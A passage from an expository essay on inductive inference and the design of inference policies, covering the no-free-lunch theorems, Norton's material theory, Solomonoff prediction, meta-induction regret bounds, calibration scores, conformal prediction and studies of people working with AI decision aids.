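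Wolpert denies that his theorem depends on believing in a uniform world. He also has a result that averages over all priors. If one algorithm beats another under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the rest, as with the chemist and her colleague. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this just moves the uniform average up a level, where it still needs a justification. Wolpert answers that the average is a mathematical tool and expresses no view about what the world is like. But then the theorem gives no reason to think that cross-validation and its opposite are equally good choices. It shows only that a preference between them must rest on something other than logic, and Wolpert never claimed that algorithms perform equally well in practice.

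A weaker result holds without any averaging. For every algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In one textbook version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe, an algorithm that receives data on at most half of the possible inputs always has some target on which its expected error is at least 1/4, while another algorithm makes no errors on that target. This rules out a universal learner that uses only data, but it does not establish how often a designer will meet the bad situations.

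### Norton's material theory

With real wells, the chemist would look for facts about the ground. Two good tests are strong evidence about the third well if all three draw on one aquifer, but much weaker evidence if each collects water from a different field. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton (2003) argues that all inductive reasoning works like this. He compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. They have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. On Norton's view, inductive inferences are justified by domain-specific facts like these rather than by a universal schema.

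His 2021 book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, works through a case from the history of chemistry. By 1903, Marie Curie had processed tons of uranium ore residue and carried out several thousand crystallisations to obtain a few decigrams of radium. She reported that crystals of radium chloride looked exactly like those of barium chloride. Ten years later, the physicist Ernest Rutherford stated as a general fact that radium salts crystallise in the same form as the corresponding barium salts. Neither of them showed any doubt, although hardly anyone had seen a radium crystal.

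The schema "some As are B, so all As are B" doesn't explain their confidence, because it fails for most descriptions of a crystal. A chemist who finds a grain of table salt that is a perfect cube will not conclude that every grain is one, since grains come in many shapes and salt that crystallises in the presence of urea can form octahedra. She will conclude that all table salt belongs to the cubic system, a class of crystals with three equal axes at right angles, which includes cubes and octahedra. Crystallographers spent decades finding descriptions that generalise in this way.

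They also had a theory of why such descriptions generalise. In the late eighteenth century, René Just Haüy proposed that each crystalline substance is built from tiny units of a single shape. If he had been right, they could have deduced the form of all of a substance's crystals from one good crystal. But chemists found exceptions, such as carbon, which forms both graphite and diamond. By Curie's time, they could say only that a substance *generally* has one characteristic form. That still justifies inferring from a few crystals to all of them, with the risk that the substance is an exception. Curie reduced this risk by claiming that radium chloride's crystals match those of barium chloride. Radium is chemically very similar to barium, so if radium chloride had a second form, barium chloride would probably have it too, and her claim would still be true.

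Norton considers how a Bayesian might handle the case. Let H be the hypothesis that all radium chloride has the same crystal form, and let q be the chance that a sample would show that form if H were false. Three matching samples multiply the odds on H by 1/q³. Starting from even odds, the credence in H rises to 0.89 if q is 0.5, but only to 0.58 if q is 0.9. Norton objects that these numbers have no basis, and that the hard part, choosing the right description, comes before the calculation.

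A Bayesian can accept most of this. The chemistry enters through the value of q, and Norton remarks that each choice of probabilities produces a small logic adapted to its domain. Their real disagreement is over whether the numbers add anything. Norton allows them where the facts supply probabilities, as in casino games, radioactive decay and the forensic use of DNA. Elsewhere he is content to call an inference "strong", and he denies that "strong" in crystallography can be compared with "strong" in astronomy. A person may not mind this, but a diagnostic program has to combine a blood test, a scan and a patient's account of his symptoms into a single ranking of diseases, so its designers need a common scale, even if it is rough.

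### Where the licensing facts come from

The standard objection to Norton is that his account leads to a regress. Chemists learned by induction that substances generally have one crystal form. By Norton's account, some further fact must have justified that induction, and another fact must have justified the induction to that further fact. In 2003, he replied that tracing these facts back only recites the ordinary reasons scientists have for their beliefs, and that the chain might end harmlessly in brute facts of experience.

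Critics found this inadequate. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton recounts John Worrall's objection that brute facts are presumably about particular things, so somebody must have made a first generalisation. Tom Kelly imagined the moment just before anyone acquired their first piece of inductive knowledge. People then knew only what they had observed and what follows from it by deduction, and none of that knowledge seems general enough to justify an inference beyond it.

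Norton now answers that scientists can begin by assuming the fact they need. A chemist with a single crystal may suppose that each substance has one form, draw conclusions, and then test the supposition on other substances. If it fails, she has to withdraw the conclusions. In a mature science, the results end up supporting one another, and none is the foundation for all the others. Norton's example is the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, heat engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, and found in each case that whenever one capacity for work disappeared, another took its place. Each finding was supported by its own experiments.

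Norton admits that this support is partly circular. He thinks critics have to show that a particular circle does harm, as they can when a fortune-teller asks his crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable. His reply works well for a science that has had many chances to go wrong. It is less helpful at the start, because a chemist with one crystal could suppose any number of things. Norton has no general account of which suppositions to try first, and a preference among untested suppositions is much like a prior.

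The regress is a smaller problem for a designer of inference policies than for a philosopher trying to answer the sceptic, because the designer can take her facts from existing sciences. Norton's theory suggests that she should study those facts and decide how to describe the cases before she compares algorithms. It is little help in a domain that nobody understands yet.

### General procedures with local inputs

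Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with Norton that inductions rest on local assumptions, but they think general procedures are still possible. The philosopher Elliott Sober had noticed a mistake in the sceptic's usual argument. Every induction needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. A general procedure can therefore let the assumption be chosen to suit each case.

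Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user is prepared to consider. A Bayesian program, for example, needs a prior before it can run. Another common method picks whichever hypothesis in the model makes the fewest errors on the examples. Theorists can prove that such procedures do well *if* the model is right. Brown's theorem is a guarantee of this kind, since it holds relative to the reasoner's own prior. The no-free-lunch theorems don't undermine these guarantees, because they apply to algorithms whose only input is data.

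For Lehner's purposes, Bayes' rule becomes an inference policy only when combined with a prior. Bayes' rule with a prior for wells and Bayes' rule with a prior for crystals are therefore different policies. The designer has to choose the prior using her knowledge of the domain. If she chooses the wrong one, the proofs no longer apply to her system.

### Simplicity as a universal prior

A more ambitious defence of generality applies the same preference for simple hypotheses in every domain. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data in some fixed programming language. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, since a very short program prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list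 itself.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with all programs at once. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L. After each new bit of data, you discard the programs that predicted it wrongly, then predict whichever next bit has more of the remaining weight behind it. Suppose the data come from a program 100 bits long. Each time you predict wrongly, you discard at least half the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below 2^−100, because the true program is never discarded. You can therefore make at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence lasts.

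This guarantee is useful only for data that a fairly short program could produce, so it doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, although it seems to. Such data are rare. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the ways to label 100 items "yes" or "no" have a description more than 10 bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. The no-free-lunch theorems average uniformly over all labellings, and almost all of those are patternless.

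Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, argue that the problems people want to solve belong to the minority of possible problems that are simple, and that neural networks suit them because they too are biased towards simple patterns. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, and that language models were more likely to generate low-complexity sequences even before training. This is good evidence that one learner can serve many domains. But it is evidence about the world, obtained by induction, so a designer whose domain is unlike the ones tested can't take it for granted.

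Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Changing languages alters the complexity of any data by at most the length of a translator between them. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, the limit on mistakes may rise from 100 to 1,100, which rules nothing out in a domain with 200 cases. Norton makes a similar point about fitting curves. A scientist studying growth will prefer an exponential curve to a fifth-degree polynomial that fits equally well, even though the exponential has infinitely many terms when written as a sum of powers. She regards the exponential as simple because exponentials appear in the laws of growth. Norton concludes that appeals to simplicity are indirect appeals to facts about the domain.

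### Putnam's diagonal argument

Solomonoff's method also can't be run exactly on any computer, because no program can always determine which other programs will eventually print another bit. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable substitute must fail on some learnable sequence. Given any program that predicts the next bit from the previous ones, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is wrong every time, but the sequence is computable, so a different program can predict it perfectly.

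For example, suppose a predictor starts by guessing 0 and afterwards guesses that the next bit will repeat the last one. It gets every bit of the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on wrong. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem because the sequence that would defeat it is uncomputable, and the method's guarantees don't cover uncomputable sequences.

Gordon Belot took this further in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020). As Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe his results, every computable learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same situations and in others too. So some learners are better than others, contrary to the slogan that all are equivalent, but none is best. Every computable learner also has an "evil twin", which does well only where the original does not.

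### Combining policies by their track record

A designer who can't find one policy for everything might run several and let their records decide between them. Theorists of online learning have proved that this can work without any assumption about how the data arise. Suppose K policies each make a prediction between 0 and 1 in every round. The true answer, 0 or 1, then comes to light, and each policy's loss is the distance between its prediction and the truth. A combined forecaster predicts a weighted average of the K predictions. If the number of rounds T is known in advance, it can guarantee that its total loss exceeds that of the best single policy by at most

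√((T/2) ln K)

The excess is called regret. The proof has four steps.

1. Each policy starts with a weight of 1. After every round, the forecaster multiplies its weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number that controls how fast weights fall. If the best policy has a total loss of L, its final weight is e^(−ηL), so the sum of all the weights can't end below that.
2. If the policies' weighted average loss in a round is a, the sum of the weights shrinks to at most e^(−ηa + η²/8) times its previous size. This follows from a standard result, Hoeffding's lemma. The combined forecaster's own loss in the round is no more than a.
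3. The sum starts at K. Over T rounds, it therefore ends no higher than K × e^(−ηA + Tη²/8), where A is the total of the average losses. Comparing this with the figure in step 1 and taking logarithms gives A − L ≤ (ln K)/η + Tη/8.
4. Setting η to √(8 ln K / T) makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and it becomes √((T/2) ln K).

With 10 policies and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 per round. Over a million rounds, it is at most about 0.001 per round. Increasing the number of policies from 10 to 1,000 raises the limit for 1,000 rounds only to 59.

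The weights must change gradually. Suppose two policies take turns being right. A system that instead copies whichever has the better record so far can switch just too late every time and lose almost every round, while each policy loses only half of them.

Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, calls this kind of strategy meta-induction and uses it to answer sceptics about induction. It is compatible with Wolpert's theorem because the regret bound is relative to the available policies. If the true answers are fair coin tosses, every policy has an expected loss of 500 points in 1,000 rounds, and so does the combined forecaster. The luckiest of ten independent guessers will lose about 476. The combined forecaster's regret is then about 24, which is within the bound even though its predictions are no better than chance. Wolpert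 agrees that there is no conflict. His theorem compares the average performance of algorithms taken separately, while the regret bound depends on the forecaster's losses being tied to those of the policies it copies.

The bound therefore guarantees little if all the policies are poor. If the best of ten loses 480 points, the combination might lose 514, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. In a short run, the guarantee is weak even when one policy is good, since the limit for ten policies over 20 rounds is 4.8 points. The forecaster must also learn the truth after every round. A spam filter may nearly meet this requirement, but a program that predicts whether patients will survive for ten years does not. And the bound applies to losses that add up case by case, so it does not guarantee the reliability that Lehner's designers wanted.

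Wolpert also objects that scientists rarely work in the way the bound requires, because they don't revise their theories after every observation and they consider only a few at a time. Revising less often does raise the limit: if the forecaster changes its weights only once every 100 rounds, the same proof gives 339 points over 1,000 rounds, ten times as high. Having few theories lowers the limit, but the best of those few may not be very good.

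Schurz tries to justify ordinary induction through meta-induction. He argues that scientific methods have the best record so far, so a meta-inductivist should now rely on them. Henderson (2023) argues in *Crossing Levels* that this step needs an untenable approximation condition. Schurz (2023) concedes that the condition is too strong but replies that a much weaker one is enough. Pitts (2023) worries in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* that the argument could justify something other than scientific induction, such as divination. Wolpert accused Schurz of relying on a prior that is uniform over frequencies. Schurz (2023) denies this in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, and the regret bound supports him because its proof uses no prior over worlds.

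*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) raises a more general doubt about using a higher-level method to choose methods. Any procedure for deciding whether a formal framework is adequate must itself be chosen, so the original problem returns one level up. The paper presents this as going beyond what the no-free-lunch theorems prove. Meta-induction is a partial counterexample, because its guarantee holds in every possible world. But someone still has to choose the list of policies and the measure of loss, and no regret bound can show that those choices were good.

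### General theories for limited reasoners

Coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved, and no real reasoner can meet that requirement. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) offers a theory for reasoners who are still working out which statements are logically true. It treats credences as market prices for tickets that each pay 1 if a particular mathematical statement is true. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from her prices while risking only a limited amount. This is weaker than the Dutch book standard because it ignores bookmakers who need too much computation or whose winnings are bounded.

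The paper proves several results from this one condition. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the reasoner's credences in statements of the form "the nth digit of π is 7" settle near 1/10 as n grows, before she has computed those digits. When a fast program can list a series of theorems, she learns to believe them long before she finds the proofs. In the limit, her credences become coherent.

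Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach from beliefs to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and sees only the reward of the option it takes. Its hypotheses are programs that output a recommended option and an estimate of its reward. The agent has to keep testing hypotheses whose estimates exceed what it otherwise expects to get, and follow those whose recommendations yield at least the estimated reward. Such an agent learns, for instance, to value a lottery at its average payout. The theory also covers games in which other players predict the agent, where assuming that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs can lead to contradictions.

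Although both theories are general and describe agents that a computer could run, they avoid Putnam's argument by competing only with a limited class of rivals and using more computation than any member of that class. A logical inductor takes longer to run than any of the traders it has to resist. Similarly, Solomonoff's method is uncomputable and competes with computable predictors.

The drawback for a designer is that these guarantees apply only in the long run. An agent could behave absurdly for its first billion decisions and still satisfy either theory. The known algorithm for logical induction is also far too slow to use. The regret bound is a much weaker guarantee, but it gives a figure for 1,000 rounds, which a designer can compare with the errors her users will tolerate.

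## Setting the requirements: accuracy, reliability and the person who uses the answer

Before comparing policies, a designer has to decide what requirements their output must meet, which depend on who will use it. A program that sets a drug dose by itself needs to be right as often as possible, while one that advises a doctor also has to help her judge when to trust it. Lehner calls these two requirements accuracy and reliability, and argues that a policy sometimes has to give up some accuracy to guarantee reliability.

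### Two scores

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain, c, every day. Let a be 1 if it then rains and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, here averaged over the days, measures accuracy:

B = average of (c − a)²

To measure reliability, put all the days with the same forecast into one group, and let ā be the proportion of days in the group on which it rained. The calibration score compares the forecasts with these proportions:

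K = average of (c − ā)²

A forecaster is perfectly reliable when K is 0. The Brier score is B = K + R, where the refinement score R is the average of (a − ā)². R is high when each group mixes wet and dry days.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates this with a town where it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before wet days and 0% before dry ones. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly reliable, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. A third forecaster says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones. He is unreliable, with a calibration score of 0.0625, but this makes up his entire Brier score, so he is much more accurate than the one who always says 50%.

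Anyone with the third forecaster's record could correct him by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. This lowers K and leaves R unchanged, so it improves both accuracy and reliability. The two requirements conflict only when nobody has the information to make such corrections.

### Lehner's conflict

Lehner imagines an inference system that serves several decision systems, any of which may query any statement. Suppose a delivery firm uses such an inference system to plan routes to an island. Statement a is "the bridge is open" and statement b is "the ferry is running". The system is given p(a) = 0.8 and p(b) = 0.6, but not the probability that both are true.

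Two statements, a and b, can each be true or false, so there are four possible states. A compound statement such as "a or b" is true in some of these states and false in the others. There are 16 ways to choose a set of states, so the system may have to assign credences to 16 different statements.

For a and b alone, the expected squared error is easy to calculate. A credence of 0.8 in a has an expected error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A credence of 0.6 in b has an expected error of 0.24, and a credence of 0.5 in anything has 0.25. Lehner compares four pairs of credences:

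| Credence in a | Credence in b | Expected error on a and b | Reliability over all 16 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | no guarantee |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.41 | guaranteed on average |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.49 | guaranteed on average |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | exact in every case |

For the last row, the system ignores both probabilities and gives each statement a credence equal to the proportion of possible states in which it is true. The proof that this is always reliable takes three steps.

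1. Suppose there are n possible states, one of which is the actual one. The number of statements that are true in exactly k states is the number of ways to choose k things from n, written C(n, k).
2. Such a statement is true if its k states include the actual one. The other k − 1 states can then be any of the remaining n − 1, so C(n − 1, k − 1) of the statements are true.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives k/n, which is the credence that the system assigned to all these statements.

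In the delivery example, six statements are each true in two of the four states, and each gets a credence of 0.5. Exactly three of the six are true, whatever the state of the bridge and the ferry.

The second row of the table keeps the probability of a and counts states for everything else. The system divides 0.8 equally between the two states in which the bridge is open, and 0.2 equally between the other two. "The bridge is open and the ferry is running" and "the bridge is open and the ferry is not running" both get 0.4. One of these statements is true when the bridge is open, which happens 80% of the time, and neither is true otherwise. On average, therefore, 40% of them are true, which matches the probability assigned to each. The third row does the same with b.

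The guarantee disappears if the system uses both probabilities. The bridge is open 80% of the time and the ferry is out of service 40% of the time, so both are available at least 40% of the time. They are both available at most 60% of the time, which is how often the ferry runs. The rules of probability allow any value in between. If the system treats the two as independent, it gives "a and b" a credence of 0.48. But if the ferry never runs when the bridge is closed, "a and b" is true 60% of the time, and no other statement has a credence of 0.48 to offset the error. Choosing another value doesn't help, because at least one group of statements with equal credences will always have errors that need not cancel.

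Pollock argues in *Probable Probabilities* that independence is a reasonable default until there is evidence against it. There could easily be such evidence for a bridge and a ferry exposed to the same storms, since one storm could close both.

### Is this kind of reliability worth having?

The main objection to state counting is that its reliability means very little. The proof works in every possible world, so it can't depend on any information the system has about this one. Here the system ignores the fact that the bridge is open 80% of the time. The ratio of states can be informative if the system has learned from experience which states to rule out, but the guarantee holds even if it has learned nothing.

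The problem gets worse as the number of statements grows. Twenty basic statements produce more than a million states. Pollock points out that if you pick a random subset of a set of 10,000,000 objects, there is a 99% chance that its size is within about 0.08% of half the total. Nearly all compound statements are therefore true in very close to half the states, so a system that counts states will give them a credence of about 0.5.

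The guarantee also gives equal weight to every statement, whereas users ask about only a few. Suppose a dispatcher asks every morning whether the ferry is running. A system that counts states always answers 0.5, but the ferry runs on 60% of mornings, so the system isn't reliable on the questions the dispatcher asks. If users asked only about a and b, credences of 0.8 and 0.6 would be both reliable and more accurate. Lehner grants this, and argues for guaranteed reliability on the grounds that designers can't predict the questions. But unpredictable questions need not be spread evenly over all possible statements. People are more likely to ask whether the ferry is running than whether exactly one of the two routes is available.

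The conflict therefore arises only when the designers want a guarantee in advance, for every statement, without data on how often the statements are true together. A few months of records for the bridge and the ferry would give a good estimate of p(a and b) and remove most of the conflict.

### What a Bayesian expects

By its own credences, a coherent system will be reliable in the long run. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. His forecasts can be tested on any set of days, provided that the decision to include each day is made before its weather is known. If the set grows without limit, a coherent forecaster must be certain that the gap between his average forecast for those days and the proportion that are wet will shrink to zero. Given everything he knows when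 he makes each forecast, the expected difference between the outcome and his forecast is zero, so he expects his errors to average out, like the gains and losses in a long series of fair bets.

Dawid found this result troubling. Few real forecasters are perfectly calibrated, yet a coherent one must assign a probability of zero to being miscalibrated in the long run. Suppose it rains on 80% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 50% chance of rain. The sensible reaction is for him to start treating his 50% forecasts as 80%, but Dawid showed that this is incoherent, because his forecasts should already account for his record. Dawid wondered whether some coherent prior could include the corrections for every such test in advance, but Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

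In a published comment, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that the theorem is about the infinitely distant future, so no finite run of errors contradicts it. He added that coherence doesn't guarantee a good match with the world. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no other is coherent. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, without feedback on the outcomes, a forecaster can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if he regards them as independent.

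Dawid thought the dilemma would be harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its designers never regard it as infallible and they change or discard it when its predictions clash with the records. This fits Lehner's separation between the designer and the policy. It also means that a designer has to test the program's reliability, because she can't infer it from the program's coherence.

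### Reliability without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can guarantee reliability without knowing anything about the weather, if he makes some of his choices at random. Any fixed rule can fail, because an opponent who knows the rule can choose weather that goes against every forecast, as in Putnam's diagonal argument.

A simple later method shows how randomness helps. Suppose that it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 60% and too rarely on days with a forecast of 61%. A neighbouring pair like this always exists unless some forecast has been exactly right so far. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, and the larger the accumulated error of one, the more likely he is to pick the other. Whether or not it rains, the expected increase in one squared error nearly cancels the expected decrease in the other. Total error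 therefore grows slowly, and the average error shrinks.

This makes reliability a poor test of expertise. Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score instead, and show how to make an expert's forecasts more reliable without losing the expertise. When the expert says 70%, you look up the earlier days on which he said 70% and announce the proportion that were wet. In the long run, this lowers his Brier score by at least his calibration score, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. Like the regret bound for combining policies, this guarantee requires feedback after every forecast.

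Reliability is still valuable to users. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. She should carry it whenever the probability of rain is at least 0.1. If the forecasts are reliable, she can apply this rule to them directly. But if it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 5%, she will follow the rule, leave the umbrella at home on those days and lose an average of 0.18, when she would lose only 0.08 by carrying it.

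Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, proved a general version. A forecaster's calibration error, measured in a user's own losses, equals her regret, which is how much less she would have lost by making a different choice on all the days with a given forecast. Forecasts that are reliable in the long run therefore leave no regret for any user who maximises expected utility, whatever she is deciding, as long as her possible losses are bounded. This is a strong reason to require reliability when the designer doesn't know who the users will be, although reliable forecasts may still be uninformative.

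### Guarantees for groups and for sets of answers

A score can also be reliable overall and wrong for some of the people it describes. Suppose 1,000 patients have a risk score of 0.3 and 300 of them suffer a complication, so the score is reliable. If 100 of these patients have a rare medical history and 60 of those 100 suffer the complication, the score is only half their actual risk.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) explains that designers can't simply recalibrate each group separately when the groups overlap or are too numerous to list. Multicalibration partly answers the objection that a score can be reliable without being informative, because a program that gives everyone the average risk fails this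 requirement if two of the groups have different risks. With a rich enough collection of groups, a multicalibrated score also supports nearly optimal decisions for many different users. But someone has to choose the groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that standard methods give guarantees only for groups that the designers specified or an automatic audit flagged.

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers rather than a credence, and guarantees that the list includes the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For example, a clinic could use 99 past patients whose diseases are known to decide which diseases to list for a new patient. It ranks, from highest to lowest, the probabilities that a diagnostic program gave to each past patient's true disease. It then lists every disease to which the program gives the new patient a probability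 at least as high as the 90th in the ranking. If the new patient is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely, the probability given to her true disease is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking that includes her. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case her disease is on the list.

This is a counting argument like Lehner's, but it averages over patients instead of statements, and the list depends on the new patient's symptoms. The average can still hide failures. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a program can reach 90% by covering every familiar case and missing the unfamiliar ones. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the guarantee may not hold if the population changes. According to *Non-exchangeable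 Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), guaranteeing the same coverage for every possible patient is impossible in general. Designers therefore have to specify in advance which kinds of change they expect, which requires knowledge of their domain.

The choice between credences and lists also depends on the user. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) matches calibrated credences to people who maximise expected utility, and lists to people who want to limit how badly things can go. A doctor with that second aim can choose a treatment that would be tolerable for every disease on the list.

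### Advice that a person may reject

Users of a decision aid don't have to follow it. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, calculated what this freedom can cost. Their aid is right 70% of the time, and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. She considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but can't tell good advice from bad. When she rejects the advice, she has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Her overall success rate is

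0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

She would do better to ignore the aid completely, and better still to obey it every time.

Suppose instead that she accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad. Out of 1,000 problems, the aid is right on 700, and she accepts its answer on 490 of those. She rejects 210 correct answers and 210 wrong ones, and solves 40% of these 420 problems herself, which adds 168. Her success rate is about 66%, still below the 70% she would get by always accepting. To beat 70%, she would have to judge the advice correctly about 78% of the time.

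A third user decides whether to consult the aid before she starts work. She can predict with 70% accuracy whether she would solve a problem herself. She works alone on 42% of the problems and gets them right, and on another 12% and gets them wrong. On the remaining 46%, she accepts the aid's answer, which is right 70% of the time. Her success rate is 74.2%, higher than she or the aid would achieve alone.

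The difference between the two users comes entirely from time, so it doesn't show that knowing your own abilities is more useful than knowing the aid's. If the second user were still right 60% of the time after rejecting advice, she would also reach 74.2%.

The result also depends on the user and the aid making different mistakes. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of the problems, which is the highest success rate that any way of choosing between their answers could achieve. But if the aid solves every problem the user can solve, plus a few more, the third user's success rate falls to 67%, and she should just accept the aid's answer. Lehner and colleagues therefore doubted the popular idea that decision aids should imitate human experts.

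Reliable credences can help a user decide which answers to accept, but only if they vary from problem to problem. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 50% of the time on the other half, and attaches those credences to its answers. A user who is right 60% of the time on both kinds can accept the confident answers and solve the other problems herself, for a success rate of 75%. An aid that attached 0.7 to every answer would be equally accurate and equally reliable, but she could do no better than 70% with it.

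### Evidence from people working with AI

Experiments broadly support the calculation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the direction of this second difference depended on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Combinations did 0.46 better than the human when the human was better, and 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example close to Lehner's numbers, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

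Lehner and colleagues' equation can also predict a gain when the human is more accurate than the aid. If the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its good advice and 10% of its bad advice, together they are right 68% of the time.

Even with better AI, people and AI working together still tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies differ in too many ways to show that this was the cause.

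Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed 65,840 answers from 1,621 people, some of whom received an AI's answer with an explanation but could not reply to the AI. The advice produced only 21–38% of the gain possible with perfect selection. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

Conversation worked better in a second dataset, in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a language model they could talk to. Alone, the people were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, enough to beat the model alone. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. Lehner's equation cannot account for this improvement, because its user can only accept or reject a finished answer. However,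 GPT-4o is now an old model, and people can add less to one that is nearly always right. The average loss in *AutoAnalysis* also suggests that access to generative AI isn't enough by itself.

Another option is to combine the human and AI answers by a fixed rule, so that nobody has to decide when to trust the AI. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. The study found that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group alone, because the two made different kinds of errors.

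When a person makes the final decision, even a reliable AI may be hard to use. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with a card game and 703 participants. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. For one group, the experimenters biased the visible cards, so that players tended to see too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure implied, and too many when it was less red. When their first guess was the worse choice, these players switched less often than players in the other groups, by at least 15 percentage points. Adjusting the AI's figures to allow for players' own confidence, a form of multicalibration,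 gained only about 2 points.

Advice can also change people's self-confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence. This made most participants' calibration worse, and they then accepted less of the AI's correct advice.

A designer may even have reason to make a program less reliable, if it will train people who later have to work without it. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to judge whether images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. They practised with a neural network that was 94% accurate. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate program. Another saw corrected, well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. When the novices later worked without the network, only the first group's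 calibration had improved, with its error falling from about 0.063 to 0.041. That group had learned to give less extreme answers, which suited people who were right only about 70% of the time.

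## Matching a policy to the features of the domain

Once designers know what they require, they can compare policies. Lehner discusses four: single probabilities, probability intervals, default rules and ratios of possible states.

### Single probabilities

This policy gives each statement one credence and keeps the credences coherent. It suits domains where users need a single figure, where errors add up case by case, and where the designers have good records or known chances. For example, a bank with records of a million past loans has little reason to use another policy.

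The policy is weaker when evidence is thin, because a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads about half the time in a hundred tosses with a coin that nobody has tossed. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems right for both coins.

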